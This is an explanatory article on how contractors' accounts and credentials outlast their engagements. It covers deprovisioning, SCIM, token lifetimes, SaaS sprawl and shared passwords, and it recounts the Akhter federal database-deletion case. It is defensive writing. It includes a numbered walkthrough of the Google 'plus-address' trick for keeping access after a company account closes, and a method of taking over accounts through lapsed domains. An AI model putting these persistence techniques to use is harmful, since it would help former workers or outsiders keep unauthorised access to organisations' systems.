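# Orphaned accounts and credentials that outlive a contractor's engagement

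## The accounts and credentials a contractor collects

An orphaned account is one that still works although its holder has left the organisation or nobody is responsible for it. A leftover credential is a password, key, token or certificate that still works after the engagement it served has ended. Both are common in contract work, where a person works for a client, directly or through an agency or vendor, without being its employee. When the contract ends, the client typically disables one central account, but access to other systems can last for months or years.

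TechTarget's *Residual access failures put data at risk* lists many of these other systems, including remote-access networks, shared mailboxes, file storage, finance systems and outside vendors' portals. Kevin Beaver, the security consultant who wrote it, counts external platforms among the biggest blind spots because web tools and cloud consoles can stay active indefinitely.

### Accounts, credentials and logins

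An account is a record in a system that stands for a user and carries permissions, such as the right to read a folder or start a server. A credential is anything that proves the right to use an account or resource. The *Glossary* of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a credential more narrowly, as the record that ties a person's identity to an "authenticator", such as a password or key. The broader sense suits leftover access better because some things that keep working, such as download links, don't identify a person.

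Authentication confirms that the person logging in controls the password or key tied to the account, and authorisation determines what that account may do. When a contractor leaves, a client can block one way of logging in but leave the account's permissions in place, so anyone with another working credential can still use them.

Many organisations use an identity provider, a central service that authenticates users for other applications. When a user logs in, the provider sends each application a statement about the login, which NIST calls an assertion. Using one provider for many applications is called single sign-on (SSO). An application that accepts the assertion usually opens its own session, and it may let the user create keys that work without another login through the provider. Disabling the central account prevents new assertions, but what happens to existing sessions and keys depends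 on each application.

A credential with an expiry date stops working automatically on that date. Revoking it disables it sooner. Rotation means replacing a secret with a new one and disabling the old one, which is the usual remedy when several people or programs share a secret. NIST distinguishes short-term secrets, which are useful to an attacker only for a limited period, from long-term secrets, which let an attacker impersonate the user until someone manually resets them. Most problems with leftover credentials involve long-term secrets.

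### Three ways for access to outlast a contract

Sometimes the account itself outlives the engagement. TechTarget's *orphan account* defines such an account as one that can still provide access but has no valid owner. Google Cloud's *Reconcile orphaned managed user accounts* gives a more mechanical test for clients that keep their master list of identities outside Google. An administrator exports the list of Google users and compares the email addresses with the master list, and any account without a counterpart counts as orphaned. The comparison flags some people who still work there, for instance where an address has the wrong subdomain, and misses a departed contractor whom nobody has removed from the master list. Tenable's *16.8* reproduces an older rule from a widely used set of security controls, which requires organisations to disable any account that they cannot associate with a business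 process or business owner. This rule can also catch accounts that match a name on the master list but serve no current work.

In other cases the client closes the account but a credential survives. A server may hold its own copy of the contractor's public key, or a program may keep running on a token the contractor created. Beaver points out that laptops routinely store remote-access certificates, saved passwords and session tokens for cloud services, and a contractor may well have worked on a personal machine that the client cannot wipe.

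A contractor may also learn the password to a team's shared login and will still know it after leaving. Because the login is shared, there is no personal account to close, and revoking the password without replacing it would lock out the team. Someone has to change the password and give the new one to every remaining user.

### Who knows that the contract has ended

When an employee leaves, the employer stops paying them, so payroll has a record of the departure. A contractor is often paid by an agency or vendor, and that firm or the manager who arranged the work has the end date. When a contract expires at UT Southwestern, a university medical centre in Texas, policy requires the user's supervisor or sponsor to enter the termination in the personnel system at least two business days before the planned date.

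The chain is longer at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), a report by the agency's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes the steps. The vendor has one business day after a contractor leaves to notify a contracting officer's representative, who acts for the IRS office that wanted the work. The representative completes a checklist, collects the badge and computer, and submits a request to deactivate the contractor's software access. If the vendor forgets to send the notice, or the representative does not act on it, the contractor stays "active".

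TIGTA found that 1,821 of the 18,454 supposedly active contractors in April 2023 were no longer on any ongoing contract. By October, 15 of the 1,821 still had network access, 12 of them to systems with sensitive data such as tax information. The auditors could not check 299 of the others because the IRS could not find the numbers it used to track them. About one in a hundred of those they could check had live network access, so a stale personnel record is only a warning sign.

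US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) automatically disables a departing contractor's account, but only after a supervisor or contracting officer records the departure, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Hundreds of Separated CBP Contractors Still Have System Access, OIG Finds* (2026). Departmental policy allows three days. An audit found that of 8,013 contractors who left in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, 1,208 had accounts that CBP disabled late. For 623 of those, the departure was recorded more than 30 days after the contractor left. These figures count accounts that were closed late, so the headline's "still have" overstates the finding. CBP blamed human error and its inability to track changes in account access over time, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*.

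None of this proves that contractors' accounts linger more often than employees' accounts. *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (Jamison, 2026) reports that, in the same audit, 15 per cent of the contractor accounts were closed late, compared with 20 per cent of a sample of employee accounts. But contractors' departures are harder to detect. CBP could at least use payroll data to identify departed employees, though with a delay.

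The end of a contract is also less final than a resignation. A manager may extend the contract in a chat message, or expect to bring the same person back in the autumn and see little point in removing access. Contractors also move between contracts. When TIGTA listed equipment that former contractors had not returned, the IRS replied that one of them, who held $90,818 worth, was working on a current contract. It could not produce a record to prove this. The IRS has since planned to separate contractors automatically 30 days after a contract's end date unless they are active on another one, which works only if it has those assignments on file.

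### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an AI developer hires an engineer through an agency on a six-month contract to build model evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves). The developer's IT department creates a central account with an end date. Within a week, the engineer creates a personal access token, a string that lets scripts act with the engineer's permissions on the site that stores the team's code. The engineer also creates an SSH key, a pair of cryptographic keys for logging in to servers and code repositories without a password, and a colleague copies the public half to two servers. The team gives the engineer the password for a data vendor's portal, and the engineer signs up directly for a web tool that single sign-on (SSO) does not cover.

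The engineer collects more credentials as the work grows. A cloud administrator hands over the key to a service account, which is an account for a program, here the one that runs the nightly evaluations. The engineer uses that key to sign a storage link, a web address that lets anyone who has it download a file. The engineer also lets a meeting-notes assistant read their work documents, which creates an OAuth grant, a recorded permission for one application to act in another on a user's behalf. Other keys are for a model hub, where teams publish and download models; an experiment tracker, which logs the results of each run; and another developer's model, which the team tests for comparison. During one busy week, the engineer rents a server with graphics processors (GPUs) on a personal card and claims the cost back.

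In the sixth month, the manager extends the contract by three weeks and tells only the engineer. The engineer's central account shuts off on the original end date, the engineer complains, and IT restores the account by deleting that date. On the actual last day, the engineer holds twelve accounts and credentials. This example and its expiry terms are invented, and real products and settings vary.

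| Item | Who issued it | Does it expire? | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central account | The client's IT department | Not since IT deleted the end date | The client's identity administrators |
| Directly registered web tool | The engineer, with a work address and a new password | No | The engineer, or the tool's maker on request |
| Shared vendor login | The vendor, to the whole team | No | The team's lead or the vendor, by changing the password for everyone |
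| Personal access token | The engineer, on the code site | After one year | The engineer or the client's code-site administrator |
| SSH key | The engineer, on a laptop | No | The code site's administrator, and separately the administrator of each server |
| Cloud key | The client's cloud administrator | No | The cloud administrator, at the cost of stopping the nightly run until it has a new key |
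| Signed storage link | The engineer, with the cloud key | Seven days after signing | The cloud administrator, by disabling the key that signed it |
| OAuth grant | The engineer, by approving a request | No; the assistant keeps renewing its access with a long-lived refresh token | The engineer or the administrator of the document system |
| Model-hub token | The engineer, from a personal hub account | No | The engineer; the client can only remove that account from its group |
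| Experiment-tracker key | The engineer, in the client's workspace | No | The engineer or the workspace administrator |
| Rented GPU server | The rental company, to the engineer personally | No; it runs while someone pays | The engineer or the rental company |
| Model API key | The engineer, in the client's project at the other developer | No | The project's administrators |

The engineer set up nine of the twelve without asking the IT department, so the department has no list to work from. No administrator at the client can close the web-tool account or the rented server, and the server's disk may hold copies of several other keys in the table. The cloud key looks like a credential in proper use because it belongs to a program the client still needs. It is in proper use, but a former contractor also has a copy.

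### How leftover access does harm

A former contractor may use a login that still works. A case involving an employee shows how little skill this takes. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody was told to switch the account off*, retells an account that Yad Senapathy, a former IT worker, gave to the technology news site The Register. A company with more than 1,000 staff dismissed an employee, and for several days nobody disabled the login. Human resources assumed that IT would do it, while IT was waiting for a formal request. The dismissed employee used the login to erase files, damage a database and shut other staff out of their accounts, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is one person's recollection about an unnamed company, but Beaver describes this kind of misunderstanding between departments as common. Former contractors may also use their access without meaning harm. The invented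 engineer might download an old evaluation script for a portfolio, or forget a scheduled job that keeps copying the client's data to the rented server.

Even a client with every reason to trust its former contractor is at risk, because someone else may get hold of the contractor's access. eWEEK's *Old User Accounts Pose Current Security Risks for Enterprises* describes an early case in which former employees of LendingTree, an online loan marketplace, gave their old logins to mortgage lenders, who used them to steal customer data. A thief can also steal a key without the contractor's help, by taking it from an infected home laptop or finding it in code that the contractor published without noticing it was there. The theft may go unnoticed for longer than it would with a current worker, since a warning about a strange login can end up in a mailbox that nobody reads any more.

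## What happens when the central account is switched off

Disabling a contractor's central account stops new logins through the identity provider, but it doesn't by itself close the rest of the contractor's access. The full process, known as deprovisioning, starts when someone reports that the contract has ended. The identity provider then disables the central account and notifies the connected applications. Each application has to deactivate its own account for the contractor, end active sessions and revoke tokens already in use. If nobody reports the departure, all of this access stays open, perhaps for months. A fault in a later step may leave a single application open for an hour.

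### Reporting the departure and disabling the account

The report that a contractor's work has ended is usually an entry in a personnel system or a ticket to the IT department. Some clients connect the personnel system to the identity provider, so that an end date disables the account automatically. Elsewhere, an administrator reads the ticket and disables the account by hand. The late closures at Customs and Border Protection began at this point. An identity provider cannot detect a missing report, because a contractor whose work has ended looks the same in its records as one on holiday. An end date on the account guards against a missing report unless someone deletes the date, as the IT department did in the invented example.

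Many organisations have two central directories, both made by Microsoft. Active Directory handles logins to Windows computers, file servers and often the virtual private network (VPN), which connects remote workers to the internal network. Entra ID handles logins to cloud applications. A synchronisation program copies changes from Active Directory to Entra ID every 30 minutes by default, so if an administrator disables only the Active Directory account, the Entra ID account may keep working for up to half an hour. Disabling only the Entra ID account doesn't affect the Active Directory one. Microsoft tells administrators to disable both by hand in urgent cases.

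Disabling the account does not by itself send anything to the applications where the contractor is already logged in.

### What SCIM sends to the applications

SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a standard that identity providers use to create, change or deactivate accounts in other applications. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the current version in 2015. An application that supports SCIM receives requests at a web address, and the provider uses a secret to authenticate them. To deactivate a contractor's account, the provider sends a request that identifies the contractor's record in the application and sets its "active" attribute to false. The application then updates the record and returns a confirmation.

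The standard leaves the meaning of "active" to each application. Setting it to false typically suspends the account, but an application can follow the standard by blocking only the login page, while the contractor's keys and scheduled jobs keep working. SCIM also has a delete request, after which the application must respond as if the account did not exist. Okta, another large identity provider, never sends that request for users and only sets "active" to false. Entra ID deactivates the account first, then sends the delete request once it has permanently removed the central account, normally 30 days after an administrator deletes it. Both companies have reason to be cautious, because deleting an account can destroy files that the contractor's team still needs.

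Okta notifies connected applications when an administrator deactivates a user. Entra ID collects changes and sends them in cycles, usually 20 to 40 minutes apart. If an application keeps returning errors, for instance because the provisioning secret has expired, Entra ID puts the connection in quarantine and tries much less often. After four weeks in quarantine, it switches the connection off. The contractor's account in that application stays active, and an administrator who checks only the central account will see that it is disabled and miss the one that isn't.

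Some applications accept logins through the identity provider but don't support SCIM, or offer it only on a more expensive plan. The provider can then block logins that go through it, but the application keeps the account. In such cases Okta adds a reminder to the administrator's task list, and someone has to close the account in the application by hand. Until then, a password set or a token created directly in the application may still work. The provider may also miss an account that a contractor opened by invitation under a private email address, because it was never linked to the central one. Applications that aren't connected to the identity provider receive no notice that the central account has been switched off.

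### Why blocking a login does not end a session

Disabling a contractor's central account blocks new logins, but a contractor who is already logged in to an application can keep using it until the session ends. The application gives each session an identifier at login, usually stored in a browser cookie. The browser sends that cookie with every later request, and the application looks up the session without contacting the identity provider again. Each application sets its own session limit, which may be a few hours, several weeks or, in some phone apps, no fixed period.

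A SCIM deactivation message may leave an open session running, depending on how the developers built the application. If the application checks the account's status at every request, the contractor's next click fails once "active" is false. If it checks only at login, the session continues until it would normally end. The developers can also have the application delete all of a user's sessions when the message arrives, but SCIM does not require this.

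Identity providers can send applications a separate message to end a user's sessions. In OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for single sign-on, the provider can send a signed "logout token" directly to each application, which ends the matching session even if the browser is closed. Okta's Universal Logout sends a similar request to end a user's sessions and revoke their tokens. Both methods work only with applications that support them.

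### Access tokens that applications check by themselves

Phone apps, desktop programs and scripts often use an access token, a short-lived credential sent with each request, instead of a cookie. Many tokens are small signed documents that contain the user's identity, the permissions granted, the issuer and an expiry time. The receiving application checks the signature against the issuer's public key and compares the expiry time with its own clock. It does not contact the issuer, so the check is fast and the application can keep working when the identity provider is down. For the same reason, the application will accept a valid token from a contractor whose account closed a minute earlier.

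The usual protection is to make access tokens short-lived, which limits how long they work after an account is disabled. Entra ID by default gives each token a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, averaging 75. Okta's default is an hour, and a customer that runs its own authorisation server on Okta can choose anything from five minutes to 24 hours. When an access token expires, the program normally exchanges a refresh token for a new access token, but the provider refuses if the account is disabled.

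Revoking an access token at Okta has no effect on an application that checks only the token's signature and expiry time. An application can instead check each token's validity with the issuer, which is called introspection. It then detects a revoked token at the next request, but the checks add traffic and make the application dependent on the issuer.

### Sending the revocation before the token expires

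Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is designed to cut off a disabled user quickly while services keep checking tokens locally. Entra ID notifies participating services, including Exchange Online, SharePoint Online and Teams, when an administrator disables or deletes an account, resets its password or revokes its refresh tokens. The service then rejects the user's existing access token and sends the program back to Entra ID for a new one, which Entra ID refuses to issue. Microsoft says the notice can take up to 15 minutes to take effect.

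Because the service no longer depends on expiry for safety, Entra ID lets these tokens last longer, up to 28 hours. A program that doesn't support CAE gets an ordinary token of about an hour, even when it connects to a service that does. Removing someone from a group can take up to a day to have an effect, so a client that ends a contractor's access this way cuts it off much more slowly than one that disables the account. CAE also excludes guest accounts, which organisations use to admit people from another organisation's directory. Agency staff often work through guest accounts, so the slower cut-off may apply to the people whose departures a client is least likely to notice.

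CAE mainly covers Microsoft's own services. In 2025, the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that develops login standards, approved a more general system called the Shared Signals Framework. It lets one company's system, the transmitter, send signed notices of security events to another company's system, the receiver, which can accept them as they occur or collect them at intervals. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines events such as "session revoked" and "credential change", and another defines "account disabled".

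The framework standardises the notice and leaves the response to the receiving application, which may end every session at once, ask for another login or do nothing. The two companies also have to set up the connection beforehand and agree on how to identify a user, or the receiver will get a notice it cannot match to an account. The receiver can detect a broken connection by requesting a test event and checking that it arrives.

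### A token issued two minutes too early

In the following hypothetical timeline, a contractor's program gets an access token from Entra ID two minutes before an administrator disables the account. The token is an ordinary one that lasts 75 minutes, and SCIM messages go out every 40 minutes. The contractor also has a browser session with an eight-hour limit in an application that checks accounts only at login.

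| Minute | Event | Ordinary application | Service with CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program obtains a token and the browser session starts | Accepts the token | Accepts the token |
| 2 | The administrator disables the central account | Accepts the token | Accepts the token |
| 3 | The contractor tries to log in again and Entra ID refuses | Accepts the token | Accepts the token |
| 17 | Microsoft's 15-minute allowance for the notice runs out | Accepts the token | Rejects the token by now |
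| 42 | The SCIM message has arrived by now | Accepts the token unless it checks the account at each request | Already closed |
| 75 | The ordinary token expires and Entra ID refuses to renew it | Rejects the token, or does so at minute 80 if it allows for clocks that disagree by five minutes | Already closed |
| 480 | The browser session reaches its limit | Ends the session | Already closed |

The contractor's program can use the ordinary application for 73 minutes after the account is disabled, even though every part of the system has worked as designed. With continuous access evaluation (CAE), access lasts at most 15 minutes, but if the CAE notice never arrives, the longer-lived token could work until about minute 1,680. Revoking the contractor's refresh tokens at minute 2 does not shorten the 73 minutes, because it has no effect on an access token that the provider has already issued.

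### The Akhter case

An hour can be enough to do serious damage, as a case from February 2025 shows. The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter were engineers at a company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stored data for some of them. Court documents call it "Company-1", and Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) identified it as Opexus. The company was a government contractor, but the brothers were its employees.

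Both had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015. According to Bloomberg News, they committed the offences while working as contractors for federal departments, and the offences included a plan to install a device at the State Department that would have given them remote access to its computers. An agency that used Opexus's software found the convictions during a background check on Sohaib and warned the company. Opexus dismissed both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February.

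The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives this timeline. At about 4:50 p.m. Opexus dismissed the brothers, deactivated Sohaib's VPN connection and disabled his Windows account. Five minutes later Sohaib tried to reach the company's network and failed. Muneeb got in at about the same time and told his brother he was still connected. At 4:56 Muneeb opened a government agency's database, blocked other users from connecting or making changes, and gave the command to delete it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, many with records of freedom of information requests and some with sensitive investigative files. At 4:59 and 5:44 he asked an AI tool how to erase the system logs.

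Investigators disagree about when the deletions began. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the breach, found that Muneeb deleted more than 30 databases during the dismissal meeting, as Bloomberg News reported from a copy of its findings. The indictment puts every deletion after the dismissal. If Mandiant is right, disabling both accounts at the moment of dismissal would have been too late to stop the first deletions. The higher count of 96 has better support, since prosecutors repeated it after the trial and Muneeb admitted to it in a signed statement, according to CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026).

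None of these sources explains how Muneeb stayed connected. Opexus may have left his account enabled, or disabled it without ending a connection that was already open. The company's internal report, quoted by Bloomberg News, found only that the brothers kept administrative access during the "offboarding" process. In an email to federal employees that evening, Sohaib claimed that everyone used the same username and password for the databases. If that was true, the shared password would still have worked after a personal account was closed.

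The brothers also still had their company laptops. The US Department of Justice alleged that at 6:22 p.m. Muneeb plugged a USB drive into his and copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The files were already on the laptop, so blocking its network access would not have prevented the copying. Two days later he tried at least three times to get into a laptop owned by the Department of Homeland Security. He took a federal identity card when he drove to Texas on 24 February.

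Some of the data was permanently lost. Bloomberg News found that several agencies told people their information requests from the four days beginning 14 February had been lost, and that the Export-Import Bank said the loss covered a month of requests.

Other people's passwords kept working long after the brothers lost their own access. On 1 February, while both still worked for Opexus, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's website and gave it to Muneeb, according to the US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. The department alleged that Muneeb transferred about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network to his own devices and was still using them in December 2025. The passwords gave access to hundreds of email accounts because people had reused them. Opexus could not have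 stopped this by disabling Muneeb's account, or even by resetting every password on the EEOC site.

Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026, and the judge accepted the plea, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). Reports conflict on whether he did, perhaps partly because Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out partway through the judge's questions. In May, CSO Online reported that Muneeb disputed his signed statement and was trying to have the charges dismissed. The US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, a case page updated in July, still lists his guilty plea to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud.

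On 7 May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The US Department of Justice announced that he would be sentenced on 9 September, but the July case page lists only a hearing on 16 December 2026 and doesn't say which brother it concerns. The September date had probably moved by then. If so, neither brother would be sentenced before mid-December.

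Opexus dismissed both brothers in the same meeting but closed only one's access on time. The failure lasted about an hour, so an audit that looks for accounts still open 30 days after a departure would not detect it. When a dismissal may turn hostile, the safest course is to close the person's access before the meeting starts, including open connections and database logins, and to lock the laptop remotely. An administrator should disable the account before ending its sessions, because someone whose session ends while the account still works can log in again.

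A contractor whose work ends as planned usually needs access until the last afternoon, so the client can't close everything in advance. The client can set a time for the cut-off and have someone check a few hours later that the contractor's account in each connected application is inactive and has no open sessions.

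## Accounts that single sign-on does not control

Checking the connected applications still misses any accounts the contractor has elsewhere. In *The Kill Switch Myth*, Yambari (2025) estimates that disabling the central account may remove only 20 to 40 per cent of a person's access. He is the chief technology officer of Zluri, which sells software for removing the remaining access, and he gives no data for the range. It is easier to identify which kinds of account are missed than to measure their share.

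### How these accounts arise

Often someone on the team needs a web tool quickly, registers with a work email address and a card, and invites the contractor. Software that runs on its maker's servers and opens in a browser is called software as a service (SaaS). Zylo (2026), which sells software for tracking SaaS purchases, found that business units controlled 81 per cent of SaaS spending and IT departments 15 per cent. Spending through expense claims had risen 267 per cent in a year, and ChatGPT was the application that employees expensed most. The tool's maker has an email address and a card number for the customer, and neither changes when the contractor's contract ends, so the account stays open.

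In other cases the IT department knows about the tool but cannot connect it to single sign-on. Many vendors include single sign-on only in their "enterprise" licence, as Wood explains in *Enhancing SaaS Security Through Single Sign-On* (Zylo, 2024). A team of five that is happy with the basic plan may decide that separate passwords are good enough.

If the team later upgrades the tool and connects it to single sign-on, the old passwords may still work. Valence Security's *Offboarding Under Pressure* (2026) lists GitHub, NetSuite and Salesforce among the applications that often allow this. A contractor who has forgotten the password can request a reset link, which the application sends to the address on the account. Closing the contractor's mailbox at the client prevents this unless the account uses a private or agency address. To remove the local passwords, an administrator has to turn off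 every login method except single sign-on in the application's own settings. This step is easy to miss because single sign-on works without it.

Many contractors never get an email address at the client and work as guests. Tailscale, whose software connects an organisation's computers in a private network, normally requires all members of a network to log in through one identity provider, but customers can invite contractors who use a different one. Tailscale's *Security Bulletins* describe a 2024 mistake that shows how separate the guests' logins are. When customers changed providers, an internal Tailscale tool switched their guests too, leaving 55 people with a login on record that they could not use. Tailscale then switched them back to their previous providers.

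A contractor invited to an application as a guest signs in with an account from a provider that the client doesn't run. If the account belongs to the contractor's agency, the agency will probably disable it when the contractor leaves the agency, perhaps years after the client's project. If it is a personal Google account, only the contractor has a reason to close it. So the client has to remove the guest from each application they were invited to.

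Some accounts are in a vendor's own system, such as the portal where a data supplier delivers files. The vendor creates the contractor's login and keeps the list of users. If the client has no administrator there, only the vendor can close the account, and it won't know to do so until someone asks.

### More applications than the client has listed

SaaS sprawl is the growth of web applications beyond those the client has listed. The client can't reliably remove a contractor from an unlisted application, because it isn't on the departure checklist, no administrator knows to look for it, and the contractor may be the only person who remembers the account.

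Most counts of the applications organisations use come from companies that sell software for managing them, and the counts differ widely. Torii's *The SaaS Benchmark Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 831 applications per organisation. It classes 61.3 per cent as "shadow IT", which people use without the IT department's review, and only 15.5 per cent as formally approved. The breakdown also includes blocked applications, about 17 per cent, so 831 probably overstates the number in use. BetterCloud's *The 2026 State of SaaS report* (2026), a survey of 525 IT and security workers, gives much lower numbers. The average at mid-sized organisations rose from 116 to 164 in a year, and across all respondents 56 per cent of applications had IT approval. An earlier count by Zylo put the average at 275.

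Much of the gap comes from differences in what each company can detect. Torii includes browser activity and direct sign-ups, and argues that most other counts miss applications because they are based only on purchases. Survey respondents can report only the applications they know about.

The share of applications behind single sign-on is just as uncertain. Wood puts it at 21 per cent. Atwell (2025), in *70% of IT and security pros say SSO is falling short*, writes for the password-manager company 1Password that 34 per cent of a company's applications are not behind it, which leaves 66 per cent that are. Both figures could be true of the same company. If it uses 300 applications, the IT department knows of 90, and 60 of those use single sign-on, then single sign-on covers two thirds of the applications the department knows of and a fifth of the total. Wood's figure may also be old. She attributes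 it to Zylo's 2026 index, but the chart beside it is dated 2024, and Zylo printed the same figure in an earlier version of the article.

BriefGlance's *Disconnected Apps* (2026) reports that 30 per cent of applications are disconnected, which is close to Atwell's figure, and that 40 per cent of those are critical to the business. Both percentages come from Cerby, another seller, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. None of these numbers is reliable enough to plan around, but even the lowest means that disabling the central account may do nothing in about three applications in ten.

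### The "Sign in with Google" weakness

According to Torii, applications most often enter a company through Google's sign-up button. In December 2023, Truffle Security, which makes software that finds leaked passwords and keys, showed in *Google OAuth is broken (sort of)* a way to keep access to such applications after a company Google account is closed. An administrator might reasonably expect closing the account to end access everywhere, because the button looks like single sign-on.

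The method relies on two ordinary features. Google lets people create a personal Google account on an address from another mail provider. Company mail on Google Workspace, Google's package of email and office software for organisations, also ignores anything after a plus sign, so a message to jo+x@client.example reaches jo@client.example. A contractor called Jo could use them like this:

1. While the client's mailbox still works, Jo registers a personal Google account under jo+x@client.example.
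2. Google sends a confirmation message, which arrives in Jo's usual mailbox, and Jo confirms the address.
3. Jo opens the client's workspace in a chat or video service and chooses "Sign in with Google" with the new account.
4. Google sends the service a signed statement containing the email address. The service sees that it ends in client.example and lets Jo in.
5. The contract ends and the client closes Jo's company account. The personal account belongs to Jo, so it keeps working, and so does the login in step 4.

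Truffle Security did this with Slack and Zoom, and reported that the extra account did not appear in the client's Google user lists or administrator settings. The method needs a mailbox on the client's domain, so a contractor who has only ever had an agency address cannot use it directly. However, some support systems turn each customer's emails into a ticket with its own address on the company's domain, and let the customer read the replies. An outsider could register a Google account with the ticket's address and find the confirmation message in the ticket.

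Google's statement contains a field that would stop Jo if services checked it. The field, "hd" (hosted domain), names the organisation that manages the account, and Google omits it for personal accounts. Most of the services that Truffle Security tested ignored this field and used the email address. Tailscale was among the affected services, so a former worker could have stayed connected to a company's private network. Tailscale learned of the problem on 21 December and blocked accounts like Jo's the same day, according to its *TS-2023-009* (2023).

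There is little evidence that former workers have used the trick. Nudge Security's *Google OAuth vulnerabilities explained* (2025) claims that it is "happening today" but also says that nobody has reported a case. The company, which sells software for finding unlisted applications, was itself affected. A search of its customers' systems found only known test accounts.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 4 August 2023. Google paid a $1,337 reward in October but had changed nothing when the post appeared 134 days after the report. Kaspersky's *Google OAuth and phantom accounts* adds that Google rated the problem low in priority and severity. Google has since maintained that each service must make the right checks. It tells developers that the domain of an email address is not enough to show that an organisation manages the account, and that they must check "hd" when they admit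 only an organisation's members. A client cannot see from outside whether a service makes these checks, so it has to ask.

People can still create personal Google accounts with company addresses. Google's *Transfer unmanaged personal accounts* warns administrators that they have no control over these accounts and that a former employee might keep using one to access company resources. Google's *Prevent creation of unmanaged user accounts* describes two ways to prevent new ones. Clients can stop most of them by blocking Google's confirmation messages at their mail server. They can also create a managed user for every address, but this seems a poor defence here because anyone can form a new address by adding a plus sign and some text to an existing one.

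Google describes a way to make the owner of an existing personal account stop using a company address for it. The administrator creates a company account with the same address and immediately deletes it, which forces the owner to choose another address at the next login. The personal account and its data remain. A service that has already linked the account to a user may still recognise it, so the administrator should also remove the user from that service.

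### When a company's domain lapses

A second weakness appears after a company closes and stops paying for its domain. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Dylan Ayrey, Truffle Security's chief executive, describes buying a failed startup's domain, opening a new Google Workspace on it and re-creating former employees' addresses. The old email was gone, but "Sign in with Google" opened the employees' existing accounts in ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and personnel systems that held social security numbers. A contractor with an address at the company would be just as exposed.

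SC Media's *Millions of online accounts tied to failed startups can be taken over* reports that Ayrey found 116,481 such domains for sale. He estimated that more than ten million accounts were involved by multiplying 100,000 domains by an assumed ten employees per domain and ten services per employee, but the experiment covered only one domain.

The "hd" check does not help, because the buyer does control the domain. Google points to "sub", a number in the same signed statement that is unique to each Google account. The re-created account has a new number, so a service that identifies people by "sub" will not let the buyer into the old account. Parad, in *Are millions of accounts vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw?*, blames the services for using email addresses instead. Ayrey replies that "sub" is unreliable, citing an unnamed engineer at a large technology company who saw it change in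 0.04 per cent of logins. A single figure from an anonymous source is weak evidence, and Google told SecurityWeek that it had no evidence of such changes (*Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*).

Ayrey's argument is stronger when it concerns the organisation's workspace. Many services let anyone with a matching domain join as a new user and then show them the full list of members. A correct "sub" check on old accounts doesn't prevent that, which is why Ayrey also asked Google for a permanent number for each organisation. Parad himself points out that someone who buys the domain can skip Google, set up ordinary email on it and request password resets.

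Google first declined to act, then reopened the report in December 2024 and paid Ayrey $1,337. Ayrey understood that a fix was coming, but Google told SecurityWeek that none was necessary. By 15 January 2025, Google had added a warning to its documentation against identifying users by email address, according to The Hacker News' *Google OAuth Vulnerability* (2025). In April 2026, *Supporting Google Account username change in your app* (Reimers, Steier and Strickland, 2026) still recommended that services move to "sub", now because Google lets users in the United States change their Gmail addresses. A service that relies on the address may fail to recognise customers who change theirs.

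If a staffing agency closes and its domain lapses, whoever buys the domain could try password resets on the guest accounts that the agency's contractors left at clients still in business. A closing company can prevent this by deleting its accounts first or by continuing to renew the domain.

### Putting everything behind single sign-on

The common advice is to connect every application to the identity provider and allow no other login. Where a client can do this, leftover local passwords no longer work, and neither does the plus-sign trick. To prevent that trick, Truffle Security recommends disabling Google logins and enforcing SAML, an older standard through which the client's identity provider confirms each user's identity. Open sessions and tokens still have to be dealt with separately.

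The advice doesn't work for applications that the IT department doesn't know about, or for known ones that don't support SAML. For the rest, the client may have to buy the enterprise licence for every user of a tool that only a few people need. Wood suggests having people log in to the tool with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account that itself requires login through the client's identity provider, which is cheaper and, according to Wood, nearly as secure. With Google, that holds only if the tool checks "hd", because otherwise the problem of Jo's extra account returns.

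It makes sense to spend first on applications that hold source code, customer records or other material whose loss would seriously harm the client. For cheaper tools, a client can at least control who joins. Tailscale customers can require an administrator to approve each new user. Proof's *Block Unmanaged Account Creation with Command Center* describes a setting that stops people from registering with a client's email domain unless the client has invited them. These controls don't remove a guest whom someone invited properly and then forgot, so each tool also needs a named person to close accounts by hand.

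A few accounts should stay outside single sign-on. If the identity provider fails, or an administrator locks everyone out with a wrong setting, nobody can log in through it to fix the problem. Clients therefore keep emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, for the identity provider and for essential systems such as the main cloud account. The usual precautions are a long password or a physical security key kept in a safe, and an alert whenever anyone logs in. A contractor who helped run those systems may know the password or hold the key, so the client has to change the password and recover the key on the contractor's last day.

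## Shared accounts and passwords

When a contractor leaves, the password for any login they shared needs to be changed, just as an emergency password does. The service cannot distinguish between people who use the same password, so an administrator cannot block one of them without blocking the rest. A signing key that a developer has copied raises the same problem.

### What rotation costs

Changing a shared password when a contractor leaves disrupts work for the people who stay. Many services accept only one password per account at a time, so the change locks out anyone who hasn't yet received the new password and any program that still uses the old one.

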